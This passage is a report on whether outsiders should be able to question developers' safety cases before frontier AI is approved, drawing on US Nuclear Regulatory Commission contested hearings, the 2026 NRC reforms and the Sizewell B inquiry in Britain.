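# Third-party rights to question developers' safety cases before frontier AI is approved

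## Safety cases, approval proceedings and questioning rights

A safety case is a developer's structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write safety cases for the authorities that license them. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In some older industries, third parties can challenge the safety claims before the authority decides. They may include residents near a proposed reactor or the government of a neighbouring country. It is unsettled whether anyone should have an enforceable right of this kind over frontier AI, how to prevent its abuse, and who should decide which questions are reasonable.

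### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. They spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt the older approach, under which a builder mainly had to follow design rules. A builder can satisfy every rule about valves without considering what happens when two valves fail together. A safety case requires the builder to argue that the plant as a whole does not pose unacceptable risk, and that there is enough evidence to believe this.

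The usual reference for AI is Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report takes its definition from that paper and from one by Clymer and colleagues of the same year. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts:

- Objectives set out what "safe enough" means, often as a limit on the probability of a given harm.
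- Arguments break the objective into smaller claims which, if all of them are true, add up to it.
- Evidence supports the smaller claims. It can be test results, mathematical models, expert judgement or records of how the company works.
- Scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the version of the system, who can use it and for how long.

The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue its way out of that.

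Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI assistant that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument, known as an inability argument, is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. The developer draws up a set of red lines, which are capabilities that would make the harm possible, and shows that the model falls short of each. The evidence includes the test reports and scripts, the expert consultation behind the choice of red lines, and a report from outside red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The scope includes a margin for a year of better prompting and surrounding software and for a limited amount of further training. Once that margin is used up, the developer must write a new safety case. The sketch is an illustration,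 and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound.

Even in this short example, an outsider could ask why the figure is 1,000 deaths and not 100, whether the red lines cover every route to a disaster, whether the testers pushed the model hard enough, and whether a margin meant to last a year will do so. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a particular step a defeater, and most good questions raise one. Someone with only the published document can often check whether the smaller claims are enough to establish the objective. Checking whether the evidence supports each claim usually requires the underlying records, which the developer holds.

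The problem will probably get worse as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to work for early safety cases but to fail once models had the dangerous capabilities. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, so the argument is already harder to make, at least for cyberattacks. A developer that can't make it has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model can be trusted with its capabilities. The methods for supporting such claims are immature, and they may depend on the model's inner workings or on how the company trained it, which are hard for outsiders to study from a distance.

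### Why the developer writes it

The developer writes the safety case because it knows the most. AI expertise is concentrated in the companies, as Buhl and colleagues point out, and some of what their staff know is hard to convey even under a duty to share information. A regulator that wrote detailed rules for safe practice instead would understand the systems less well than the people it regulated, and its rules would quickly become outdated. California's frontier AI law, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it, rests on the same reasoning, so companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, and the government verifies.

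The drawback is that the developer arguing for a product's safety also wants to release it. Feakins and colleagues use the engineering term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely endorse a decision already made. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found "important gaps" in a Google DeepMind safety case.

Buhl and colleagues also concede that safety cases can be harder for outsiders to check than rules. Rules are usually public and short enough for third parties to read, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly confidential, so outsiders have trouble telling whether the regulator has reviewed it properly. A government that replaces rules with safety cases therefore gains flexibility but loses some public scrutiny, and a right to ask questions is one way to restore it.

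Publishing safety cases would not be enough for outsiders to scrutinize them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that give outsiders access generally do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are seldom public, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, because a full account of a model's safeguards would help someone trying to defeat them.

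As a remedy, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could receive a "risk case", a third party's argument against the developer's safety case, alongside the safety case itself. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence has examined and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This objection has some force against risk cases but less against questioning, because a questioner only has to show that one necessary step in the safety case lacks support, not build a complete argument that the system is dangerous.

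### What an approval proceeding is

An approval proceeding is a formal process in which an authority decides whether an activity may begin. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, defines a licence broadly to include any permit, certificate, approval or other form of permission. Parties to a proceeding can be individuals, companies, associations or other agencies. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate.

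Approval differs from the arrangements people tend to confuse with it mainly in that the activity has to wait for permission. A company that publishes a safety report can proceed without permission, and a reader who finds a flaw in the report can only complain publicly. A company may instead have to notify an authority, but the authority may have no power to act on the information. Buhl and colleagues describe such a scheme, in which developers would submit safety cases to a regulator that could neither penalise them nor restrict deployment. They think it could be a sensible interim step while the regulator learns.

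Auditing is the closest practice to third-party questioning. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor would see far more than any member of the public and might well catch more errors than a hearing would. But the auditor only gives an opinion, and someone else decides how to act on it. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version. People whom the system might harm do not take part in the audit and cannot make the auditor examine a particular doubt.

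An approval proceeding need not include third parties. An authority can lawfully read the safety case, settle its concerns privately with the applicant and grant the licence. A questioning right, meaning an enforceable entitlement to question the developer and get answers before the decision, exists only if lawmakers add it.

### The ladder of involvement

Outsiders can take part to very different degrees. For example, a biosecurity charity might suspect that a developer's testers gave up too soon when they tried to get a model to help with a dangerous pathogen. How far the charity can pursue that suspicion depends on the level of participation the law allows.

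1. Reading a summary. The charity learns that the model stayed below the red line. It learns nothing about how long the testers tried.
2. Commenting. The charity sends its doubts to the authority, which may have to consider them. The developer owes no reply.
3. Submitting written questions that the developer must answer. The charity asks how many hours the testers spent, what training they had and which techniques they used. It gets a reply, though lawyers may have drafted it, and a vague one can end the matter if the rules allow only one round.
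4. Having the presiding officer ask. The presiding officer is the judge, inspector or panel that runs a hearing. The charity hands over its questions, and the officer chooses which to put to the developer's witnesses. This weeds out repetition and grandstanding. It can also lose a good technical question that the officer did not understand.
5. Cross-examining. The charity's lawyer or expert questions the head of testing live and follows up when an answer slides past the point.
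6. Appealing. After the decision, the charity asks a court or a higher authority to set it aside, for example because the developer never answered properly.

The right to question begins with written questions, the first stage at which the developer must answer. Appeal is the last stage, but much of its effect comes earlier, because an officer who knows that a court may review a refusal has a reason to explain it.

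A stronger right to question is not always more useful. A toxicologist with the full test logs and three rounds of written questions will probably find out more than a barrister who can cross-examine for a day but has only the summary. Formal hearings also do not guarantee cross-examination. The *Administrative Procedure Act*'s rules for formal hearings, in the National Archives text, let a party cross-examine only as far as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. When the application is for an initial licence, the agency may take some or all of the evidence in writing if this does not prejudice a party.

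### Who would be asking

The regulator asks most of the questions under any regime, and it wants a decision it can defend. When it also decides on approval, it is not a third party, though another agency or a foreign regulator would be. It may have legal powers to demand information, but it is often short of staff. Buhl and colleagues warn that governments may need to pay more than they usually do to attract experts, and that a regulator that relies on industry for its knowledge of safety practice may develop less of its own.

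An affected state, one that an activity approved elsewhere could harm, knows its own hospitals, power grids and enemies. It may also have a capable testing body, but it lacks jurisdiction. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that most developers of the leading models are in the United States and China, outside the United Kingdom's legal reach. An affected state wants to protect its people, but it may also want to learn about a strategic technology, and the approving state will consider this when deciding which documents to hand over.

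Rival developers are the hardest case because they are the outsiders best placed to spot a test that makes the model look better than it is, but they also have the clearest interest in delaying the model or learning how it works. Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Fladgate. In the same month Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules could look like "moat digging". He was discussing a different proposal, a waiver to let the leading laboratories coordinate on safety, but the same worry applies here, since an established firm with a right to question every newcomer could use it to keep newcomers out.

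Civil-society groups vary widely. Some employ specialists who have followed a technology for decades, and a group can pool the money and time that a hearing takes. Some want a safer version of the product, while others want no product and so benefit from any delay. Individuals typically have the least technical knowledge, but what they know is the most specific. A nurse, for example, may know how a clinic really uses an AI assistant, which the developer may never have considered. Brundage and colleagues observe that the people who bear the consequences of frontier AI have little ability to scrutinise or contest it. Rules of standing make it hard to give them that ability, because many legal systems require people to show likely personal harm before they may take part. A test based on distance from the site can identify the neighbours of a reactor. For a model that anyone with an internet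 connection can use, it doesn't help decide whether nobody qualifies or several billion people do.

### Seven questions to put to any regime

Regimes with similar written rules can differ greatly in what an outsider can find out. Seven questions reveal the differences.

1. Who may ask? A regime may admit anyone, or only people who show standing, or only governments.
2. About what? Questions may have to stay within the safety case or may reach behind it. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, whereas engineers elsewhere start the document at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. If questions must stay within a document of the narrower sort, nobody gets to ask about choices the company made in training. The risk threshold itself may also be off limits.
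3. With which documents? A questioner may have the summary, a redacted version or the full evidence. A protective order, which lets named people see confidential material if they promise not to disclose it, is a common compromise.
4. In what form? This is the rung of the ladder: comments, written questions, questions through the presiding officer or live cross-examination.
5. With what duty to answer? An answer may be voluntary, or the developer may owe it by a deadline and under oath. It matters whether the developer can refuse by calling the material secret.
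6. Who rules on disputes? Somebody has to decide whether a question is relevant and whether an answer is good enough. In US formal hearings that can be the agency itself, one or more of its members or an administrative law judge, and the agency must provide for excluding "irrelevant, immaterial, or unduly repetitious evidence".
7. What effect do the answers have? Under the same US rules the transcript, the exhibits and the papers filed are the only record on which the agency may decide, so a damaging answer stays in front of the decision-maker. Elsewhere an authority may be free to hear everyone out and decide on other grounds.

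The rules for questioning safety cases depend on one another. Letting everyone ask questions is of little use if nobody may see the test results. A strict duty to answer those questions also achieves little if the authority can disregard what it hears.

For frontier AI, most of the seven questions have no answer yet, because there is seldom an approval proceeding. Governance relies mostly on disclosure, audit and informal review. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a plan in which federal review before release was voluntary. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that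 the United Kingdom had no legislative framework for frontier AI. That month Australia's government announced mandatory protections but had not yet published a draft law, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). No frontier AI regime known to be in force at the end of November gave outsiders a right to cross-examine a developer before approval.

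## Contested hearings before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

US nuclear licensing has long given outsiders a right to question developers' safety cases, a right they lack with frontier AI. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, now administers it. Section 189a of the act requires the NRC to hold a hearing if anyone whose interest a licence may affect requests one, and to admit that person as a party. Lawyers call this a contested hearing. The same section requires a hearing on every application to build a power reactor, even if nobody objects, but only the agency asks questions in these mandatory hearings.

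The NRC has to deal with objections to a new reactor before approving it. But since 1983, it has been able to put a change to an existing licence into effect before holding the hearing, if it finds that the change involves no significant hazard.

### Getting a question admitted

A case opens when the NRC publishes a notice about an application. Under the procedures in force since 2004 (Part 2 of the NRC's regulations), outsiders then usually have 60 days to file a petition. Petitioners must show standing and raise at least one contention, a specific and supported objection. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board rules on the petition. The board normally has three judges, typically a lawyer and two people with technical training. The judges work for the NRC but not for the staff who review the application.

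Standing is the easier part of getting a hearing. Someone who lives within about 50 miles of a reactor generally has standing without proving how an accident would reach them. A group has standing if a member who lives that close authorises it to represent them. A state, local government or tribe with the plant on its territory doesn't have to show standing. About 17 million people lived within 50 miles of the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, so distance did little to limit who could take part there.

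The contention test keeps out far more people. Under section 2.309(f) of the regulations, a petitioner has to do six things for every contention:

1. State the specific issue of law or fact.
2. Explain briefly the basis for it.
3. Show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding.
4. Show that it is material, meaning that it bears on a finding the NRC must make to grant the licence.
5. Set out the facts or expert opinions that support it, with references to sources and documents.
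6. Show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by identifying the parts of the application that are wrong or the required information that is missing.

Suppose a resident believes that a proposed reactor could flood. A contention that the riverbank is unsuitable for a reactor would fail, because it disputes nothing in the application and has no supporting evidence. The board would probably admit a contention that the applicant's flood calculation leaves out rainfall records after 1990, if the resident included a hydrologist's statement that later storms would overtop the flood wall. The hydrologist doesn't have to be right, since the board is only deciding whether there is a dispute to hear.

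The Commission, the five presidential appointees who head the agency, has called the test for getting a hearing "strict by design". Petitioners could once get a hearing on thin grounds and then use it to look for support. In an earlier notice, the NRC described a longstanding concern that its hearings were less effective than they could be, and traced its attempts to fix this to individual cases in 1983 and a rule in 1989. The 1989 rule began requiring facts or expert opinion at the outset. This keeps out guesswork, but it also means that outsiders have to find and often pay an expert before seeing the applicant's internal documents, a likely place to find flaws. Reactor applications are at least largely public, but a safety case for an AI model may not be.

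Petitioners can't raise some issues in a licensing case, however good their evidence. They generally can't challenge an NRC regulation, so someone who thinks the permitted radiation dose is too high has to ask the agency to change the rule. The scope of the proceeding can also be narrow. When an old reactor's licence comes up for renewal, the safety questions concern how the operator will manage ageing parts. Boards have refused to hear arguments about evacuation plans, on the ground that the NRC supervises those all the time, though evacuation may be the main worry for people who live near a reactor.

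### From disclosure to appeal

Once the board admits a contention, each party has 30 days to give the others the names of its experts on that subject, their analyses, the relevant documents in its possession and a list of the documents it is withholding as privileged. The parties must do this without being asked. In the usual kind of hearing they can't request much more, because there are no depositions or written interrogatories. They must also keep their disclosures up to date. The NRC's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012) changed the schedule for these updates from every 14 days to monthly.

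The public version of an application omits trade secrets and security details. A petitioner who needs them to write a contention can ask for access, normally within ten days of the notice, and must explain why the public version isn't enough. If the board grants access under a protective order, the petitioner's lawyers and experts can use the material in a closed session, but they can't share it with the residents they represent.

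Each side submits most of its evidence in writing, first as witness testimony with a statement of its position and then as a rebuttal. The oral hearing that follows is mainly for questions about this testimony. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so once the board admits a contention, the objector doesn't have to prove the plant unsafe. The board then issues an initial decision, which can clear the application, reject it or require conditions.

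A losing party can ask the Commission to review the decision, and a petitioner can appeal immediately if the board rejects all of its contentions. Only some challengers can then go to a federal appeals court. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* describes the June 2025 ruling in *NRC v. Texas*, which concerned a licence for a private nuclear waste storage site. Some challengers had tried to join the licensing proceeding and failed. Others had only sent comments and letters, and argued that this participation should be enough to let them sue. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that only those the NRC had admitted as parties could challenge the licence in court. Someone the agency turns away can still contest the refusal itself. Otherwise, the contention test now largely decides who can sue as well as who can ask questions.

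### Who asks the questions

In most contested hearings, the judges question the witnesses. A party sends the judges a list of proposed questions for the other side's witnesses. The list stays confidential until the decision so that the witnesses can't rehearse. The judges may use, rewrite or ignore these questions, and they add their own. They can question witnesses singly or in panels.

A party that wants to cross-examine must file a motion with a plan stating the issue, the goal of the questioning and the proposed line of questions. The board may agree only if it finds cross-examination necessary "to ensure the development of an adequate record for decision". Disputes that depend on an eyewitness's credibility about a past event, or on someone's motive or intent, are an exception, and the parties get something close to a trial.

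Cross-examination is a good way to test whether a witness saw what he claims to have seen, but it is much less clearly a good way to check a stress calculation. Two technically trained judges can question an engineer about the calculation themselves, and they have no client. The argument against leaving the questioning to judges is that the objector's expert has usually spent longer on the weak point than they have, and knows what to ask next when an answer is evasive. A list of questions written in advance can't include that follow-up. British inquiries have traditionally given objectors' advocates much more room to ask it.

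The NRC's wording differs from the *Administrative Procedure Act*'s standard of full and true disclosure (5 U.S.C. § 556(d)) in a way that could matter. The act gives the party an entitlement that depends on whether the facts have come out, while the NRC's rule leaves the decision to the board and depends on whether the judges have enough to decide. A board might be satisfied with its record while a party still had good reason to think that a witness was holding something back.

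The NRC adopted this arrangement in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), which took effect that February. Before then, reactor licensing cases had generally followed courtroom practice, and the parties routinely took depositions and cross-examined witnesses.

### How the courts fixed the limits

*Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978) is the leading case on how much procedure outsiders can demand. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted the effects of nuclear waste considered in the licensing of a reactor in Vermont. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, dealt with the subject in a general rule instead. At the hearing on the rule, officials questioned the speakers, but outsiders could not cross-examine anyone. The conclusion about waste rested largely on one agency official's statement. The appeals court in Washington threw out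 that part of the rule because it thought the procedures had not tested the statement properly.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It reasoned that Congress had set the minimum procedures and that agencies could add to them, but judges should almost never do so. If a court could decide afterwards that a case had needed cross-examination, agencies would not know beforehand which procedures were enough, and would hold a full trial every time to be safe. The Court also rejected the idea that the quality of a record depends on how adversarial the procedures behind it were.

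The same judgment dealt with a reactor in Michigan, where a local group had argued, in general terms and without developing the point, that saving energy was an alternative to building the plant. The appeals court thought the agency should have followed this up. The Supreme Court disagreed, and held that people who take part in a hearing must do so meaningfully, so that the agency understands what they are claiming and why it matters. The modern contention test derives from this ruling, which allowed the agency to require a threshold showing before it looked further.

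*Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984) limited the NRC's power to exclude issues from hearings. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC required reactor operators and local authorities to rehearse their emergency plans before a plant could run at full power. It then made a rule that licensing boards need not consider the results. The rehearsals took place shortly before a plant was ready to start, so a hearing on them could delay it. The appeals court struck the rule down because the NRC itself treated a rehearsal as relevant to whether it should grant the licence, and section 189a entitles people to a hearing on the material issues behind that decision. The agency pointed out that an objector could ask it to reopen the case, but the court did not accept this as a substitute, because reopening was largely at the agency's discretion and the standard for it was high.

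In 1990 the same organisation challenged the 1989 contention rule and lost. It argued that many defects come to light only when NRC staff publish their own safety and environmental reviews, long after petitions are due, so requiring evidence at the start would exclude real problems. The appeals court held that section 189a does not prescribe how hearings must run, and that the agency could ask for support up front. Objectors could still submit late contentions when new information appeared. The court ruled only on the rule as written, and left open a later challenge if the NRC used it to exclude an issue that nobody could have raised earlier.

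In *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004), citizens' groups challenged the NRC's new limits on cross-examination. They argued that hearings on reactor licences had to follow the *Administrative Procedure Act*'s rules for formal hearings, and that the new procedures fell short of them. The NRC maintained that those rules did not apply. The appeals court in Boston did not settle that question because it found that the procedures satisfied the rules anyway. The act contains no general right to discovery, and it has never guaranteed cross-examination in every case. The act allows the cross-examination needed for a full disclosure of the facts, while the NRC's rule allows what is needed for an adequate record. The court relied on the government's assurance that these standards were the same in practice, and warned that its ruling would not protect the NRC if boards later applied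 the rule more strictly. The judges also thought the procedures might come near the limit of what the act permits, so the case gives only modest support to an agency that wants to cut cross-examination further.

### Indian Point, 2007 to 2021

In April 2007, Entergy applied to run its two working reactors at Indian Point, on the Hudson River, for 20 years beyond their licences, which were due to expire in 2013 and 2015. Three and a half months later, the NRC published a notice of the opportunity to request a hearing. New York State filed a petition that November with 32 contentions, and the environmental groups Riverkeeper and Hudson River Sloop Clearwater filed others.

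In July 2008 the board admitted some of the contentions and rejected most. More followed as the NRC's staff published their reviews. Entergy later told its investors that the board had eventually admitted 21 and merged overlapping ones into 16 issues. The issues included corrosion in buried pipes, metal fatigue, brittle parts inside the reactor vessels and the cost of cleaning up after a severe accident.

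New York won one early ruling without a hearing. Entergy had listed possible safety improvements that appeared to be worth more than they would cost, but had not finished estimating their costs. In July 2011 the board ruled that the staff had to either explain why they would not require such improvements or make sure the analysis was finished. Entergy submitted completed cost estimates in 2013.

The board heard witnesses between October and December 2012, more than five years after the application. In November 2013 it decided nine contentions, eight in Entergy's favour. New York won the ninth, over whether electrical transformers were among the parts that need a programme for managing ageing. The Commission reversed that ruling in 2015.

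The Commission also reversed a board ruling in Entergy's favor. New York had argued that the clean-up times and costs in the severe accident model came from older studies and did not suit the densely built region around New York City. The board had accepted the figures. In May 2016 the Commission found that they lacked adequate support and ordered the staff to redo part of the analysis with other values. The staff published the result in 2018. This part of the case comes closest to showing what a questioning right is for, because an outsider with local knowledge found an unsupported input in a safety calculation that the applicant, the regulator's staff and three judges had all accepted.

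The board heard three more contentions, on ageing metal parts, in November 2015, but never decided them. In January 2017 Entergy, New York and Riverkeeper announced a settlement. Entergy agreed to close one reactor by the end of April 2020 and the other a year later, and the state and Riverkeeper dropped their contentions. The NRC issued the renewed licences in September 2018, for terms ending in 2024 and 2025, and Entergy closed both reactors on the agreed dates.

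The hearing does not fully explain why Indian Point closed. New York also controlled a water-quality certificate that the renewal needed, and had refused it in 2010. Entergy, the plant's owner, cited low electricity prices. The 11 years between application and licence included about two years in which the NRC issued no final licences, after a court rejected its general findings on storing spent fuel in 2012. The delay did not shut the reactors down, because under US law a timely renewal application keeps the old licence in force until the agency decides. A company waiting to build a new plant has no existing licence to rely on, so an equally slow case would harm it far more.

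### The 2026 reforms

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and streamline public hearings. It set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an old one may keep running. A case like Indian Point could not be finished within these deadlines. The law firm Pillsbury compares the 18-month deadline with the 25 months set by the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 to speed up nuclear licensing. The NRC began the overhaul in November 2025 with an immediately effective rule that, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), withdrew a limited number of procedural rules because they were inconsistent with statutes or duplicated other binding law.

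The NRC's main proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (3 March 2026), would have required most contested cases to finish within 8 to 14 months. Hearings would have started as soon as practicable after a board admitted a contention. The parties would have had to argue the merits of a contention in their first filings, before the board ruled on whether to admit it. The proposal would also have cut back discovery and tightened the treatment of late contentions. The NRC emphasised in its summary that boards of legal and technical judges would continue to preside.

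The NRC published the final version of this proposal on 3 November 2026, and the rule applies to proceedings opened by notice on or after 3 December. Cases now fall into three tracks. Standard proceedings are for the most complex applications, such as a reactor whose design the NRC has not already approved. Focused proceedings include most licence renewals and amendments, and expedited ones cover the simplest changes, such as certain small increases in power. The NRC expects standard and focused hearings to take about 11 to 13.5 months, and expedited ones less than six. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* gives the fullest account of the rule.

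The new rule will change when a hearing starts more than how long it lasts. Hearings have generally waited for the staff to finish their technical review, but they will now start while the review is still under way. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, estimated that a hearing could begin within weeks of admission and promised that it "will never be the long pole in the tent".

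Each notice will also include a completion date for the hearing. After that date, a contention that raises a new issue must meet the standard for reopening a closed record, which under existing regulations requires showing that the issue is significant and that the new evidence would probably have changed the result. Before that date, objectors with new information face an easier test.

Disclosure has also shrunk. The staff will no longer compile a hearing file, and parties can leave out certain internal communications and nonpublic drafts, where an engineer's earlier doubts are often visible. The National Law Review describes leaving out such material as already common practice.

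The NRC dropped its proposals to require argument on the merits before a ruling on admission and to limit representation by people who are not lawyers. Both would have hurt small groups most. It kept the existing tests for standing and contentions, with two additions. A petitioner must now identify the legal requirement that a contention rests on, and state whether the contention is one of adequacy (the application handles a subject badly) or omission (the application leaves it out). The distinction matters because an applicant can usually dispose of an omission contention by supplying the missing material. An objector who thinks the new material is poor then has to file again.

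The NRC had issued its rule on mandatory hearings earlier, in April 2026. Congress made these hearings compulsory in 1957, after the Atomic Energy Commission approved a reactor near Detroit despite the doubts of its own safety advisers and declined to publish their report. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the Commission has used them at the end of licensing to check its staff's work. The NRC (2026) removed the requirement that the presiding officer make environmental findings in these hearings. That requirement dated from a 1971 ruling on the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland, in which the court held that the agency could not leave environmental issues out of hearings that covered safety. The NRC now reads the ruling as requiring only equal treatment of safety and environmental issues, so if it makes no specific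 safety findings in a mandatory hearing, it does not have to make environmental ones. It considered the change procedural and adopted it without public comment, effective 15 May.

A separate policy statement revised how the Commission conducts mandatory hearings. According to Nuclear News' *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026), the revisions apply immediately to reactor applications already under review, but not to contested hearings. The two reforms still reinforce each other, because less checking in uncontested hearings makes it matter more whether someone objects.

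### Speed against scrutiny

Industry mostly complains that hearings take too much time and money for what they find. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) calls the process formalistic, lengthy and costly, even after the overhaul of 2004, and argues that it has led to drawn-out litigation over issues with little bearing on health, safety or the environment. The agency said much the same when it announced the final rule. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that earlier hearings often took years and that the rule does not change the standards an applicant has to meet.

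The dispute over Indian Point's transformers supports the complaint. Lawyers and engineers argued for more than seven years over how to classify them, and the result was the classification Entergy had started with. But the contention test already requires every issue to be material. If boards have been hearing immaterial issues, the remedy is to apply the test properly, and deadlines won't help. Deadlines make more sense if good questions take too long to answer. Much of the lost time came from waiting for the staff, and running the hearing alongside the staff's review saves that time without excluding any questions.

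Objectors have a strong argument against starting hearings before the staff finishes its review, and the Union of Concerned Scientists made a version of it in 1990. The staff's review is the only independent technical review of the application, and outsiders often learn about the application's weaknesses from it. Several of the Indian Point contentions came out of it. An objector whose hearing begins first must find those weaknesses alone and then submit a new contention before the completion date. Compressed schedules also burden objectors more than applicants. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises that the deadlines will demand more effort earlier in the proceeding. An applicant has lawyers and engineers for this work, while a residents' group may have only one volunteer and a retired hydrologist.

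The NRC gave the public 30 days to comment on the March proposal. It took questions but no comments at its public meeting. Objectors succeeded in part, since the agency dropped the limits on non-lawyers after hearing from the public.

In October the NRC also finalised a companion rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from military and Energy Department reactors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon Department of Energy, warned that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The agency answered that it would still review every application independently. It may not have enough staff to do so, which would make outsiders' questions more important. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most senior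 and experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts.

A lawsuit is most likely to concern the treatment of late contentions. In 1984 the court held that a request to reopen the case was no substitute for a hearing on a material issue, and the 1990 ruling left open a challenge by someone whose issue could not have been raised sooner. If the staff's review revealed a defect a week after the completion date, an objector would have to meet the reopening standard to be heard at all. The NRC can reply that *Vermont Yankee* leaves procedure to the agency, that the date is public from the start, and that a serious defect would meet the standard anyway. No court has yet decided between these arguments under the new rule.

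## British nuclear inquiries from Sizewell B to the Planning Act 2008

Britain once let objectors to a nuclear power station question its builder much more freely than the NRC does, but later took away most of that freedom. Objectors had the most freedom at the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state body that generated power for England and Wales, applied to build it in January 1981. Suffolk's county and district councils objected, and the Secretary of State for Energy appointed Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, to hold an inquiry. In the British system the inspector only recommends, and a minister decides.

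The inquiry opened on 11 January 1983 and closed on 7 March 1985, after 340 days of hearings, according to the British National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry*. Layfield delivered most of his report in December 1986. He recommended approval, and the government consented in March 1987.

### Who could ask, and about what

The government let the inquiry consider whether the country needed the station, what it would cost, whether it was safe, what would happen to the waste and how construction would affect Suffolk. Objectors did not have to get a contention admitted before taking part. The economist John Kay, in *Meeting of closed minds*, counts 195 witnesses and more than 4,000 letters of objection.

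Foreigners had weaker rights. At the next inquiry under the same act, into a similar reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, more than 9,000 individuals and 350 organisations registered as objectors. Overseas objectors could not register, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Hinkley Point C*, and could appear only if the inspector let them. (Hansard is the official record of Parliament.)

As was usual at British inquiries, witnesses submitted written statements and were cross-examined on them by the other side's advocates. Their own counsel then questioned them again to address any weaknesses this had exposed. Witnesses from both the CEGB and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which had to decide separately whether to license the site, were questioned in this way. Objectors could therefore ask the regulator as well as the applicant why it thought an argument was good enough, or which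 points still concerned it.

Layfield supplemented the advocates' cases with other advice and analysis. Three assessors sat with him from the start, and a fourth joined in November 1983 to advise on transporting spent fuel. He also commissioned his own economic analysis from the Cambridge Energy Research Group. O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue, who followed the inquiry for five years, describe these methods in *The Tactics of the Sizewell B Inquiry* (1988) as additions to a procedure that was still basically adversarial. *The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry*, a paper published in *Energy Policy* during the hearings, went further and likened the result to a commission of investigation.

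The objectors were questioning a safety case that the CEGB had not finished. In 1982 Nigel Lawson, then Energy Secretary, told MPs that the CEGB expected to publish its pre-construction safety report that April, and that the inspectorate expected to publish its own report on safety issues by the end of June (Hansard, 1982). In February 1987 Stanley Orme, who spoke for the Labour opposition, complained that the inspectorate had still not received a pre-construction safety report. Both men could be right if Orme meant the version that the inspectorate needed for the licence. A committee of MPs had recommended that the inspectorate license the site before the inquiry, and the government had agreed, but Orme said that the inspectorate still could not license it two years after the hearings ended (Hansard, 1987).

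### What the inquiry cost, and who paid

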